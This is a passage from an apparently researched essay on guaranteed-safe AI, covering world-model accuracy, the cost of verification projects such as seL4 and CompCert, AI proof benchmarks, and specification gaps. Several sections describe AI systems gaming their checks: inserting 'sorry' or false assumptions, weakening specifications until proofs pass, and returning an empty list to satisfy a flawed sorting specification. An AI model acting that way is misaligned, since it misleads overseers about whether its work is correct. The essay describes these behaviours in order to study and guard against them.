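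Aguilar Martín found better tests than random play. In another game, built by hand so that random play would almost never reveal the model's flaw, the model passed all 8,156 checks and then lost every game. Replacing one of 2,000 random games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the flaw. A program that searched for errors also exposed it, after exploring only 17 positions. This supports Ammann's plan to have AI assistants look for counterexamples. However, these tests compared the model with the true game, and nobody has a complete set of rules for a hospital against which to check a draft model.

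*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) compared the content of AI-drafted world models with reference versions. All the language models could write runnable programs for nine games. Of 134 programs that passed the validity checks, only 28 matched the reference exactly. The average overlap with the reference was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, and half of the programs scored below 0.18.

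The programs added structure more often than they left it out. Adding possible events only makes the model looser, which is the safer mistake, but adding restrictions could make it unsound. The average doesn't separate the two, so someone would have to read each program to find out which it added.

The language models also disagreed about situations that had no fixed rules. Claude treated chance as part of the situation in 10 of its 11 valid models, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 1 of 11. An engineer who asked for a model of the tank might get a range of inflows from Claude and a single number from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the validity checks wouldn't reveal the difference.

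The names of environments and objects also affect the drafts. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model proposed programs for grid worlds that the agent could see only in part. The agent did worse when the researchers replaced these names with less informative labels. The language model had apparently used what it knew about lava and keys. Such knowledge is a large part of why AI drafting is fast. It could also mislead the model, since a valve that a factory calls the "safety valve" may do something else.

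The same experiments are relevant to Ammann's hope that each new generation of AI will write better models. A language model had to be strong enough to write a usable program, but beyond that point further gains in strength improved the agent's planning less. This may be because grid worlds are simple, and modeling a hospital would leave much more room for improvement.

### From games to power grids and clinics

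The language models in the game experiments had exact records of what happened, and usually the full rules. Power companies and hospitals have neither, because their sensors miss things and many of the rules that matter are laws of physics or staff habits.

Ammann names balancing energy grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials as domains where verified AI could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The thesis presents these as goals and gives no accuracy figures for world models in any of the three.

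A power grid is a promising case because the operators need to know only the total demand. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* relies on differences between individuals averaging out in such totals, and describes the approach as less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do. Suppose a million homes each use 1 kilowatt on average, give or take 1 kilowatt. If they vary independently, the total is a million kilowatts, give or take a thousand, or 0.1 per cent. But homes don't vary independently, because a cold evening raises demand in all of them at once. The operators would therefore need a limit on how extreme the weather could be, which no forecasting model provides.

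For climate, epidemics, ecology and the economy, Ammann's thesis suggests that verification may have to settle for checking that models are consistent rather than correct, because the evidence comes in many forms and the causes are uncertain. A consistent model doesn't contradict itself or the evidence it was built on. Scientists would find that useful, but it isn't enough for a safety guarantee, because a consistent model can still be wrong. For example, the claim that the tank's inflow stays between 8 and 12 litres was consistent with every reading from the dry summer, but those readings couldn't guarantee that it would hold in other conditions.

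Dalrymple and colleagues give two general replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that might be false, and a world model only makes them explicit. This is fair, and a good reason to prefer explicit assumptions where people can write them down, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee will be strong enough to use.

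Their other reply is that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably, as in many of the most worrying scenarios, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because the system would need one. But its model might be a neural network that nobody can read. The system also needs accurate predictions only for the plan it follows, and it can choose one whose results it can predict. A verifier has to cover everything that might happen under any plan it approves, which may be much harder.

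### Screening synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order want to know whether a sequence could be used to cause harm. This is a hard case for world models because one missed danger could be catastrophic, and a customer may be trying to get past the check.

Dickson's whole-body simulation would predict what a virus does to a patient. A decision to refuse an order needs only Ammann's cruder test, which checks for a protein that lets the virus into human cells, because the virus can't cause an infection without one.

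The drawback is that many harmless products would fail the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company receives 10,000 orders a month, of which 2 are dangerous and 400 are harmless but share the suspicious property. A sound test would block all 402 and let through the rest, about 96 per cent of orders. But the losses would be very uneven. Gene therapies also have to get into cells, so a laboratory that develops them might lose most of its orders while neighbouring laboratories were unaffected.

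*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a way to reduce these losses. Researchers would stockpile antibodies that neutralise the suspicious proteins, and companies would refuse only sequences for which no antibody could be found. This would let more useful products through, but it requires a second model to predict which antibodies work, and that model can also be wrong.

It is harder to settle whether the test is sound. Dickson points out that a sequence might cause harm in several ways, so a test for one of them supports only a narrow guarantee. A predictor of protein interactions that was right 98 per cent of the time would be an excellent scientific tool, but its accuracy on ordinary orders would be weak evidence of its accuracy on an order designed to produce a wrong prediction. Aguilar Martín's planner lost because a competent opponent steered play towards the rare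 positions that the model got wrong, and a determined attacker would likewise seek out sequences that the predictor gets wrong.

Omohundro's list of approved sequences avoids the need to model most of this biology by treating every unlisted sequence as dangerous. This overapproximates the danger so much that researchers couldn't order any new sequence until the biosafety board had approved it.

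## What large verification projects cost in labour, and whether AI is cutting it

Even a perfect world model provides no guarantee until somebody proves that the system meets its specification in that model. The battery's proof took two lines of arithmetic, but proofs about real software have taken specialists years. That is why Ammann's reply to the critics depends on AI doing much of the work.

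AI systems have become very good at writing proofs that a checker accepts, but there is much less evidence that they have greatly reduced the labour needed for whole verification projects.

### Twenty-five person-years for 8,700 lines of code

The best-documented project is seL4, a *microkernel*, which is the small part of an operating system that runs with full access to the hardware. It controls which programs may use which memory and devices, so one bug in it can undermine everything else on the computer. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian institute, completed the main proof in 2009. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the project, counts 8,700 lines of C code and 600 of assembly. The proof covers 7,500 of the C lines and leaves out the assembly code and the kernel's startup code.

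The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. An abstract specification states what each operation does. An executable specification, which a tool translated from a prototype in the language Haskell, adds the data structures and algorithms. The C code adds the details that make the kernel fast. The team then used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that each description allows every behaviour of the next, more detailed one.

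Suppose $s$ is a state of the C program, $\sigma$ is a state of the specification, and $s\,R\,\sigma$ means that the two match. Whenever the program can move from $s$ to $s'$, the specification must allow a move from $\sigma$ to some state $\sigma'$ that matches $s'$:

$$s\,R\,\sigma \ \text{ and }\ s \to s' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{for some } \sigma':\ \ \sigma \to \sigma' \ \text{ and }\ s'\,R\,\sigma'$$

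seL4's abstract specification is a sound overapproximation of its code, which is nearly the same condition the tank's world model had to meet. The seL4 team could turn the C language's written standard into mathematics, but there is no such standard for how much water will flow into a tank.

The team's records show where the time went:

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 0.3 |
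| Haskell prototype, including design, documentation and testing | 2 |
| Translator for the executable specification | 0.3 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| Proof tools, libraries and other groundwork | 9 |
| Proof about seL4 itself | 11 |

These add up to nearly 23 person-years. NICTA (2009) counts slightly more work on the proof and tools, for a total of 25. By either count, the proof and tools took about seven times as much work as everything else together.

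CompCert, a verified compiler by Xavier Leroy and his colleagues, took less work. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and CompCert comes with a proof that the instructions behave as the original program should. Its developers wrote the compiler and the proof in the proof assistant Coq. As of 2009, the project totalled 42,000 lines and had taken about three person-years. The compiler made up 14 per cent of the lines, the definitions of the languages 10 per cent, and the proof the other 76 per cent.

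| | seL4 (2009) | CompCert (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code | 7,500 lines of C | about 5,900 lines of Coq |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | about 32,000 lines |
| Total effort | 25 person-years | 3 person-years |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 27 | 5 |
| Lines of code per person-year | 300 | about 2,000 |

The two columns are only roughly comparable, because seL4's figures include the tools its team had to build first, and because Coq's programming language is more compact than C and much easier to reason about. In the IronFleet project of 2015, Microsoft researchers built and verified two distributed systems, which run on several machines at once, in about 3.7 person-years.

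CompCert's developers also avoided proving some algorithms correct by checking their output instead. For example, a compiler has to decide which values will share the processor's few registers. The usual heuristic for this is hard to prove correct, so the developers left it unverified and wrote a small, verified checker for its output. The checker confirms, among other things, that no two values in use at the same time share a register. Compilation stops if the check fails. Guaranteed-safe AI proposes the same division of labour, with an untrusted AI system in place of the heuristic.

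In both projects, people wrote the proofs by hand, and their pace hardly rose. Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011) gave CompCert's size as 50,000 lines after four person-years. Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* puts it at about 100,000 lines after six, as of 2018. That is roughly 17,000 lines per person-year, only about a fifth more than the 14,000 in 2009, although computation became far cheaper in those nine years.

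At seL4's rate, verifying a program of a million lines would take more than 3,000 person-years. The seL4 team thought a second kernel would take much less work, about 8 person-years including the design and the code, because the tools now existed. At that rate, a million lines would take about 900 person-years, nearly half the effort that went into Cyc. But even this estimate holds only if effort grows in proportion to program size, and there are reasons to expect it to grow faster.

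### Invariants and the price of a change

Most of the work went into *invariants*, statements that are true before and after every operation. The battery had one invariant, $T \le 45$, and one operation, a minute of charging. The seL4 team proved more than 150 invariants. One is that certain chains of references in memory never form loops. Another is that if one object refers to a second, the second contains a reference from which the kernel can find the first. The kernel relies on this when it deletes an object, because any reference left behind would later point to memory that another program is using.

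Every operation has to preserve every invariant. A kernel with 50 operations and 150 invariants would have 7,500 combinations to prove. Most are trivial, because most operations don't change most of the data, but the proof has to cover them all. If doubling the kernel's size doubles both numbers, there are 30,000 combinations.

Finding the right invariants is hard because an invariant may be true but too weak to show that the next operation preserves it. The prover then has to strengthen it and redo every proof that used the old version. The stage that linked seL4's two specifications took 8 person-years. About 80 per cent of that effort went into invariants, and the rest went into showing that the specifications matched.

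Changes to the kernel show the same effect. The team added an operation that runs a short sequence of existing ones. It took a day to write and less than a week to verify, because it interacted with little else. Another change introduced a single-use permission to answer a message. It affected less than 5 per cent of the code but broke several invariants about how the kernel creates and deletes permissions. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17 per cent of the original proof effort.

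In a third, larger change, the team added interrupts, page tables and separate address spaces to an early version of the kernel. They modified 12 per cent of the prototype's code and added another 37 per cent. Verifying the kernel again took one and a half to two person-years.

This labour would recur often for a hospital, because its world model has to change whenever the hospital does, whereas engineers who verify a kernel can decide when to change it.

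### What the labour bought

By NICTA's count, testing found 16 bugs and verification found 460. Of those found by verification, 160 were in the C code and about 150 each were in the design and the specification. Many were simple typing errors, and some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

The project was also cheap for high-security software, at $6 million according to NICTA. Certifying a kernel of that size at a high level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, would have cost about $87 million by an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 a line. That certification would not have required a proof about the code. A second verified kernel would take an estimated 8 person-years, only about twice the labour of an ordinary kernel. So verified software is rare only partly because of its high cost, and also because most software buyers don't demand anything near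 this level of assurance.

DARPA's HACMS programme tested how well such assurance protects against attackers. Engineers put seL4 and other high-assurance software on an unmanned Boeing helicopter, and in 2015 professional hackers had six weeks to try to take control of it. They started with access to part of its computer system, which real attackers would first have had to gain, but failed to reach the flight controls.

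seL4 kept the less trusted programs on board away from the critical ones, so a small verified component protected a much larger system and the engineers did not have to verify everything. This is good evidence for Omohundro's kind of gatekeeper, which also blocks a few dangerous routes and leaves most of the system unverified. It isn't evidence about physical world models, because the hackers attacked software and the proof did not cover how the helicopter flies.

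seL4's proof has assumptions of its own. In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the processor worked correctly, and relied on ordinary testing for some operations on the processor's caches. A proof that reached further down would have needed a more detailed model of the hardware.

### How an AI system repairs its own proof

Language models now write many proofs by trial and error, using the checker's error messages to revise failed attempts. Suppose the engineers want a function that returns the temperature of the hottest cell in a battery pack. Their specification requires the result to be at least as high as every cell's temperature and equal to one of them.

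The model proposes a loop that goes through the cells and stores the highest temperature so far. The code is correct, but the checker rejects it because nothing connects the stored number to the cells the loop has already passed. The model receives the error message and adds an invariant stating that after $i$ cells, the stored number is at least as high as each of the first $i$ temperatures and equal to one of them. The checker confirms that the invariant holds after the first cell, that each pass through the loop preserves it, and that at the end it implies the specification, and then accepts the program.

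A person could have supplied the invariant in a minute. But the model can do this for thousands of functions at once, and nobody has to read its failed attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 20 per cent, the chance of at least one success is 67 per cent after 5 attempts and 99 per cent after 20. Real attempts are less independent, since a model that misses an idea once will often miss it again. Still, the loop turns computation into proofs with hardly any human work, as Sutton recommends.

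The loop also rewards cheating. Lean accepts "sorry" in place of a missing proof, with a warning, and other languages let a programmer assume something false, which makes anything provable. A model might also weaken the specification until it is trivial. Researchers therefore check each answer for these tricks and prevent the model from changing the specification.

### What the benchmarks measured

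Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, ran this loop on thousands of short programming tasks. *Vericoding* is their word for having a language model write code together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. They used three languages. Dafny and Verus, which verifies Rust programs, fill in many small proof steps automatically, while Lean usually needs a more explicit proof. Nine models each had five attempts at most tasks and ten at some especially hard ones.

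| Task | Language | Number of tasks | Best single model | At least one of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the proof for existing code (DafnyBench) | Dafny | 782 | 89% | 97% |
| Write code and proof | Dafny | about 2,330 | 68% | 82% |
| Write code and proof | Verus | 2,166 | 31% | 44% |
| Write code and proof | Lean | 2,361 | 18% | 27% |
| Of these, tasks from the VERINA benchmark | Lean | 189 | 15% | 25% |
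| Of these, tasks from the CLEVER benchmark | Lean | 161 | 4% | 8% |

Bursuc and colleagues' headline figures are in the last column, but a developer who used a single model would have got the lower figures beside them.

The models did worst in Lean, whose small kernel gives people the best reason to trust a proof. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that the models had trained mostly on mathematics in Lean, not programs. Dafny's users get more help, but they have to trust much larger automatic reasoning software.

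The best model completed 68 per cent of DafnyBench's proofs in June 2024 and 89 per cent a little over a year later. On miniF2F, a set of formal problems mostly from mathematics competitions, the best score rose from about 50 per cent in mid-2024 to 99.6 per cent in August 2025. All these models are old, so the Lean results in particular probably understate what AI can do today.

The small size of the tasks is a more lasting limitation. Most have solutions of fewer than 100 lines, and many involve a single function, so they don't test whether a model can find 150 invariants that fit together. The models wrote code easily but had more trouble with proofs, and they failed more often as solutions got longer. On 62 tasks about arithmetic with very long numbers, which cryptography needs, the best model solved 26 per cent in Dafny and 3 per cent in Verus.

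Bursuc and colleagues also read a random sample of the successful answers. The specification was too weak in about 9 per cent of them and poorly translated from another language in another 15 per cent, so nearly a quarter of the sampled proofs were valid but did not prove what the original task intended. Adding a description in ordinary English did not help the models significantly.

More recent work has moved towards whole projects. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses Dalek Bench, where a model must complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing code repository. This is closer to the seL4 team's daily work, because a proof there depends on definitions and theorems that other people wrote for other purposes.

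### Research mathematics at machine speed

The strongest evidence that AI can write long proofs now comes from mathematics. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. Its GPT-6 Astra model had found the solutions before the model was released. Quartz (2026) reports that the accompanying Lean proofs contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

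thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000. seL4 cost $240,000 per person-year, so the $200 spent on each solution would have paid for less than two hours of that team's time. But the estimate covers finding the solutions, not turning them into Lean.

OpenAI has described people's role in two ways. In the announcement that thezvi quotes, people used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that staff also helped to formalise the proofs. Without a count of their hours, the saving in human labour is hard to estimate.

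Five weeks later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, along with a Lean version. The question had been open for about 90 years. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on it and produced 130 billion tokens of output. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean.

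The seL4 proof took about nine times as much effort as the design and code, whereas formalising the Navier–Stokes proof took about a fifth as long as finding it. These are different kinds of work, and the 17 hours of elapsed time may have involved a great deal of computation. Even so, formalising the proof is no longer the slow part, at least for a theorem that a company badly wants to prove. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the whole effort used millions of dollars' worth of computing.

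Outsiders have examined this proof more closely than the others. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe it is technically correct but find its 166 pages very hard to learn from. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the written proof with the Lean version and found that they differ. For example, one step in the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean theorem needs five. For another step, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument.

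Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Their point is that the Lean proof can't show that it is right, which they illustrate with school algebra. The polynomial

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x-1)^2(x+1)$$

is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a correct Lean proof with the correct factors. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

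This matters a lot to mathematicians, who want to understand and reuse the argument. It matters less for a certificate, because the engineers only need to know that the battery stays below 45 °C in the model, and any valid proof establishes that. But they do have to read the formal statement of the theorem. Mathematicians had posed the questions in both of OpenAI's releases long before, but the formal statements came with the Lean proofs.

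### Hundreds of results, less than half of them in Lean

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it has not yet made public. They cover 372 groups of related results and come from an evaluation in which the model tried about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. People edited at least one manuscript for readability.

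Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. It had warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. An AI system that can write hundreds of papers in a few weeks produces more mathematics than referees can read, so formal checking becomes more valuable as the number of papers grows.

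Reports conflict on how far outsiders have checked OpenAI's mathematical results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the advisory group OpenAI consulted confirmed them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them. Engadget also notes that OpenAI did not publish its prompts or the computing time for each problem. It quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one go as unverified until others can replicate them with the model.

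| Release | Computing | What people did | Lean proofs | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten results, August 2026 | About $2,000 to find the solutions | Prepared manuscripts with the model; helped with Lean | All ten | Lean proofs are public |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Reportedly millions of dollars | Chose the problem and ran the agents | Yes, after 17 hours | Mathematicians believe it; Lean and written proofs differ |
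| 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | Selected and organised the results; edited at least one paper | About 42% of main results | Has only begun |

Together these releases are strong evidence that formal proofs won't always need large teams of specialists. They are weaker evidence that the same is true of software verification. OpenAI could try 4,000 problems and publish the ones that worked, but a company that needs a verified controller for a power grid can't choose an easier problem. Software also keeps changing, unlike a proved theorem. The statement of a famous theorem usually fits on a page, while seL4's abstract specification has 4,900 lines.

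### Cheaper proofs and cheaper projects

How much a project saves depends on how much of its labour was proof. If proof takes up a fraction $f$ of the effort and AI makes it $s$ times cheaper, the whole project becomes cheaper by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

The seL4 team estimated that a second, similar kernel would take 2 person-years to build and 6 to prove correct, so the proof's share of the labour, $f$, is 0.75. If AI cut the proof labour to a tenth, the project would take 2.6 person-years instead of 8, about a third as much. Even if the proof took no labour, the project would still take 2 person-years, a quarter of the original total, unless AI also sped up the design and coding.

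Other projects would gain less. If the world model and specification for a hospital took 80 per cent of the effort, automating all the proofs would save only a fifth of the labour. Critics who objected to the labour were mostly concerned about world models, so progress in proof-writing addresses their objection well for kernels and compilers but only slightly for hospitals.

The seL4 records also suggest that proof labour is mixed with design work, so AI can't simply remove it. While linking the two specifications, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract one and 200 to the executable one. Roughly half were responses to bugs, and many of the rest made the proof easier. A failed proof shows that the code and the specification disagree, but somebody has to decide which is wrong. If the specification lets one program delete another's memory, for example, that might be a mistake or intended.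 Some of those 11 person-years were therefore spent working out what the kernel should do.

An AI system could take over much of this too, by proposing a correction along with each failed proof. But it might choose a correction only because it makes the proof go through. The vericoding benchmark prevents this by fixing the specification in advance. The seL4 team could not do that because it kept improving its specification.

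AI might help most with maintenance. Adding single-use permissions to seL4 took a person-year because people had to find and repair every proof that depended on the invariants the change broke. A model can try such repairs, and the proof checker will reject the bad ones, so engineers could change a verified system much more freely. However, if the AI invents new invariants that nobody understands, people will depend on the AI for every later repair.

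ARIA's cybersecurity projects could soon give a better measure of the total labour verification takes. In a six-week build, even a team of four puts in only about half a person-year. If such a team verified a system as large and intricate as seL4, and the system survived the week of attacks that follows, the labour would have fallen to about 6 per cent of the 8 person-years that seL4's developers expected a second kernel to take.

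## Can AI write the specification, and how would anyone know it is right?

Even if proofs become easy to produce, somebody still has to choose what to prove. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement is what people wanted. The difference between what a formal specification requires and what people meant is the *specification gap*. AI systems can draft specifications quickly, and computers can test the drafts in several useful ways, but the tests depend on somebody recognising a bad outcome.

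### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose an engineer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers from lowest to highest. The specification requires each number in the result $r$ to be no greater than the next:

$$r_i \le r_{i+1}\quad\text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n-1$$

where $n$ is the length of $r$. An AI system supplies a one-line program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list contains no neighbouring numbers, so none are out of order, and the proof checker accepts the program.

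The engineer forgot to require the same numbers in the result as in the input. It is easy to get this condition wrong too. If it only requires every number in the input to appear somewhere in the result, and the reverse, the function can still drop or invent repeats. The correct condition compares how often each value $v$ occurs in the input $x$ and in the result:

$$\text{count}(v, r) = \text{count}(v, x)\quad\text{for every value } v$$

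For the input [3, 1, 3], the conditions give these verdicts:

| Result | In order | Same numbers, ignoring repeats | Same counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| [1, 3] | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| [1, 1, 3] | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| [3, 1, 3] | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| [1, 3, 3] | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The conditions on order and counts leave exactly one acceptable result for any list of numbers, so only a correctly sorted list satisfies this specification. A programmer would hardly ever write a program that always returns an empty list, because programmers know what sorting is for, but a system that searches for whatever is easiest to prove could find it immediately.

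The battery's specification, $T_t \le 45$, has a similar omission. Charging a lithium-ion battery below freezing can deposit metallic lithium inside the cells, which damages them and may eventually cause a short circuit. At −10 °C, the verified charger could apply full current and its proof would still be valid, because the battery would stay far below 45 °C.

For the van in the hot shed, the world model contained a false assumption that a thermometer could expose. In the cold, it may predict every temperature correctly, so the runtime monitor never raises an alarm. The model has no variable for lithium deposits because it only has to cover effects relevant to the specification. So if people forget to forbid an outcome, the world model will probably omit it too.

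Once somebody mentions the problem, the engineers can add a short rule:

$$u_t = 0 \quad\text{whenever } T_t < 0$$

A van parked outdoors in January might then never charge, so they may also need a heater.

### Verified systems with gaps in their specifications

Experts leave such gaps too. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes that store data on several servers. They found 16 bugs, all in parts that the proofs assumed to be correct. Eleven were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and disks, three were in the tools around the verifier, and two were in specifications. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none, although mature unverified systems have many.

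One of the two specification bugs was in Microsoft's IronFleet. Its servers should carry out each request only once, even if the network delivers two copies. Otherwise, a customer might pay twice. IronFleet's code did discard duplicates, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the protection off by changing seven lines, and the altered system still passed verification. A later programmer could therefore have removed the protection without causing any proof to fail. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness didn't include discarding duplicates. They then added a comment to the code saying so.

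More recent projects where AI agents write the code and the proofs have had similar problems. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software for which the prover confirmed all 49,280 required statements. An encoder still gave wrong results for its larger settings, and the agent had swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. When the software was tested against OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the opening exchange succeeded but the first encrypted packet failed.

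The proofs for both modules covered only run-time errors, such as numbers too large for the memory reserved for them. Nobody had specified what the functions should compute. Ordinary tests caught both mistakes because testers could compare the results with published test values and independent programs. The first robot of its kind would have no independent version to compare it with.

People also disagree about what "verified" covers. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities that verification missed in two cryptographic libraries, nine of them in code without proofs. The findings of Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, summarised in its *Cryspen Series* (2026), include bugs in the formal specifications. Cryspen, the libraries' developer, had argued in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Both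 could be right, since code can match a faulty specification.

A team might even widen the gap on purpose. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), an article on software security, points out that when old code fails a new proof, an organisation under pressure to release can weaken the specification until the proof passes. It recommends reviewing changes to a specification as strictly as changes to code.

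Writing a specification can still be useful before anyone proves anything. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, but the work exposed missing safety annotations and incorrect comments about what the code needs to be safe.

### Testing a draft specification

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that the main obstacle to reliable AI-written code is translating what users want into specifications that a computer can check. He calls this *intent formalization*. For example, a user who asks for a program that removes duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] might want [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], without any number that occurred twice. A language model will pick one reading, and the code will look right either way.

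A specification can range from a few examples to a complete formal description from which software generates the program. More complete specifications rule out more mistakes but take more work to write and check. Lahiri writes that at every level, only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct, so he looks for tests that take as little of the user's time as possible.

The simplest tests use examples with known answers. A good specification accepts every correct result and rejects wrong ones. Lahiri calls the first property soundness (a different sense from the soundness of a world model) and the second completeness. To measure completeness, a computer alters correct results and counts how many altered results the specification rejects. In the sorting table, the condition on order alone rejects one of the four wrong results, or 25 per cent. Adding the condition that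 ignores repeats raises this to 50 per cent, and adding the condition on counts raises it to 100 per cent.

Such a test can find flaws that experts miss. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required everything in the result to appear in both lists, without repeats, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". Lahiri's automated test showed that an empty result would satisfy it, because it didn't require the result to include the shared elements.

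A computer can also test a specification by altering the program instead of its results. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of code and then runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be missing a requirement. For three functions in IronFleet, the tool needed averages of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to rediscover the gap about duplicate requests. This test improves with more computation, as Sutton's bitter lesson recommends, but somebody still has to decide whether each change that passes matters, because some will have removed only a convenience.

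Another check is to compare a formal specification with records of what the real system did, as *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes. Some of the safety violations that the framework's developers corrected existed only in the specification, and the code had other bugs that checking the specification could not reveal. The battery's engineers could similarly replay the histories of batteries that failed, though this would reveal only harm that has already happened. If one broke after a winter of charging without ever passing 45 °C, they would know that their rule was incomplete.

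When there is no record of a harm, an AI system can ask people about invented cases. Lahiri describes TiCoder, in which a language model writes several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. TiCoder asks the user whether a given result would be right for such an input, then discards the candidates that conflict with the answer. In a small study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84 per cent of AI-written code with TiCoder, up from 40 per cent without it.

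This approach could save a lot of human labour. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining readings, ten answers would pick out one reading from 1,024. But the questions come from differences between the candidates, so if no candidate has a rule about cold batteries, no question will cover them, however many the user answers.

An AI system can also translate the formal specification back into plain language so that people can compare it with their original request. Lahiri lists such explanations as a topic that still needs research. They should expose a rule that means something different from what its author intended, but omissions are harder to notice. "The result is in ascending order" sounds like a good description of sorting, even though it omits the requirement that the result contain the same items as the input. The translator might also describe what the author obviously meant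 instead of what the formula requires, much as GPT-6 Astra silently corrected the false algebra proof that Bastounis and colleagues gave it. A separate model given only the formula would be less likely to do this.

### How often AI-written specifications are right

The best recent measurement also shows how unreliable human specifications can be. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested AI agents on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks. Each agent read a task description in English, wrote a specification in Lean, and then tried to prove it equivalent to the benchmark's handwritten one.

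| Model behind the agent | Specifications judged valid | Specifications proved equivalent to the human one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 159 (98.8%) | 67 (41.6%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 (93.2%) | 60 (37.3%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 140 (87.0%) | 46 (28.6%) |

The two columns differ mostly because the human specifications were bad. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the 161, and the CLEVER team accepted every one. Many were slips in logic, such as writing "and" where the author meant "if". With this slip, the battery rule "if the battery is above 43 °C, use at most a tenth of full current" would become "the battery is above 43 °C and uses at most a tenth of full current", which a cooler battery could never satisfy.

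In another 13 tasks, the human specification was sound but the English description allowed a different reading. The readings differed most often over edge-case inputs. Safety rules also have to cover unusual cases, so such ambiguity would matter for them.

The first column should be read with caution because the agents judged whether their own specifications were valid. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's output by hand and found its reasoning reliable, but nobody independently confirmed each specification. A task also counted as a success if at least one of its two or three runs succeeded. With a simple prompt and a single attempt, Claude wrote a valid specification for 91 per cent of the tasks. Its errors were mostly missing constraints, like the one in the sorting example.

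Proofs often succeeded even when the specification was wrong. Claude proved 104 programs correct against human-written specifications, but 34 of those specifications were flawed. Comparing two independently written specifications exposed far more of the errors than trying to prove a program correct. This suggests having separate teams or models draft the same safety rule, then having people examine every disagreement between the drafts.

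All these tasks involve single functions. On larger systems, the results depend on how the specification is used. *Specula* (2026) reports that formal specifications generated for 48 systems helped find 249 bugs, 207 of them new. When the paper was written, 89 had been reported and the systems' maintainers had confirmed 68 of those. Such specifications are clearly useful for finding bugs, where a faulty one wastes some of a maintainer's time. But if a safety guarantee relies on a faulty specification, the fault may hide the danger that the guarantee is supposed to rule out.

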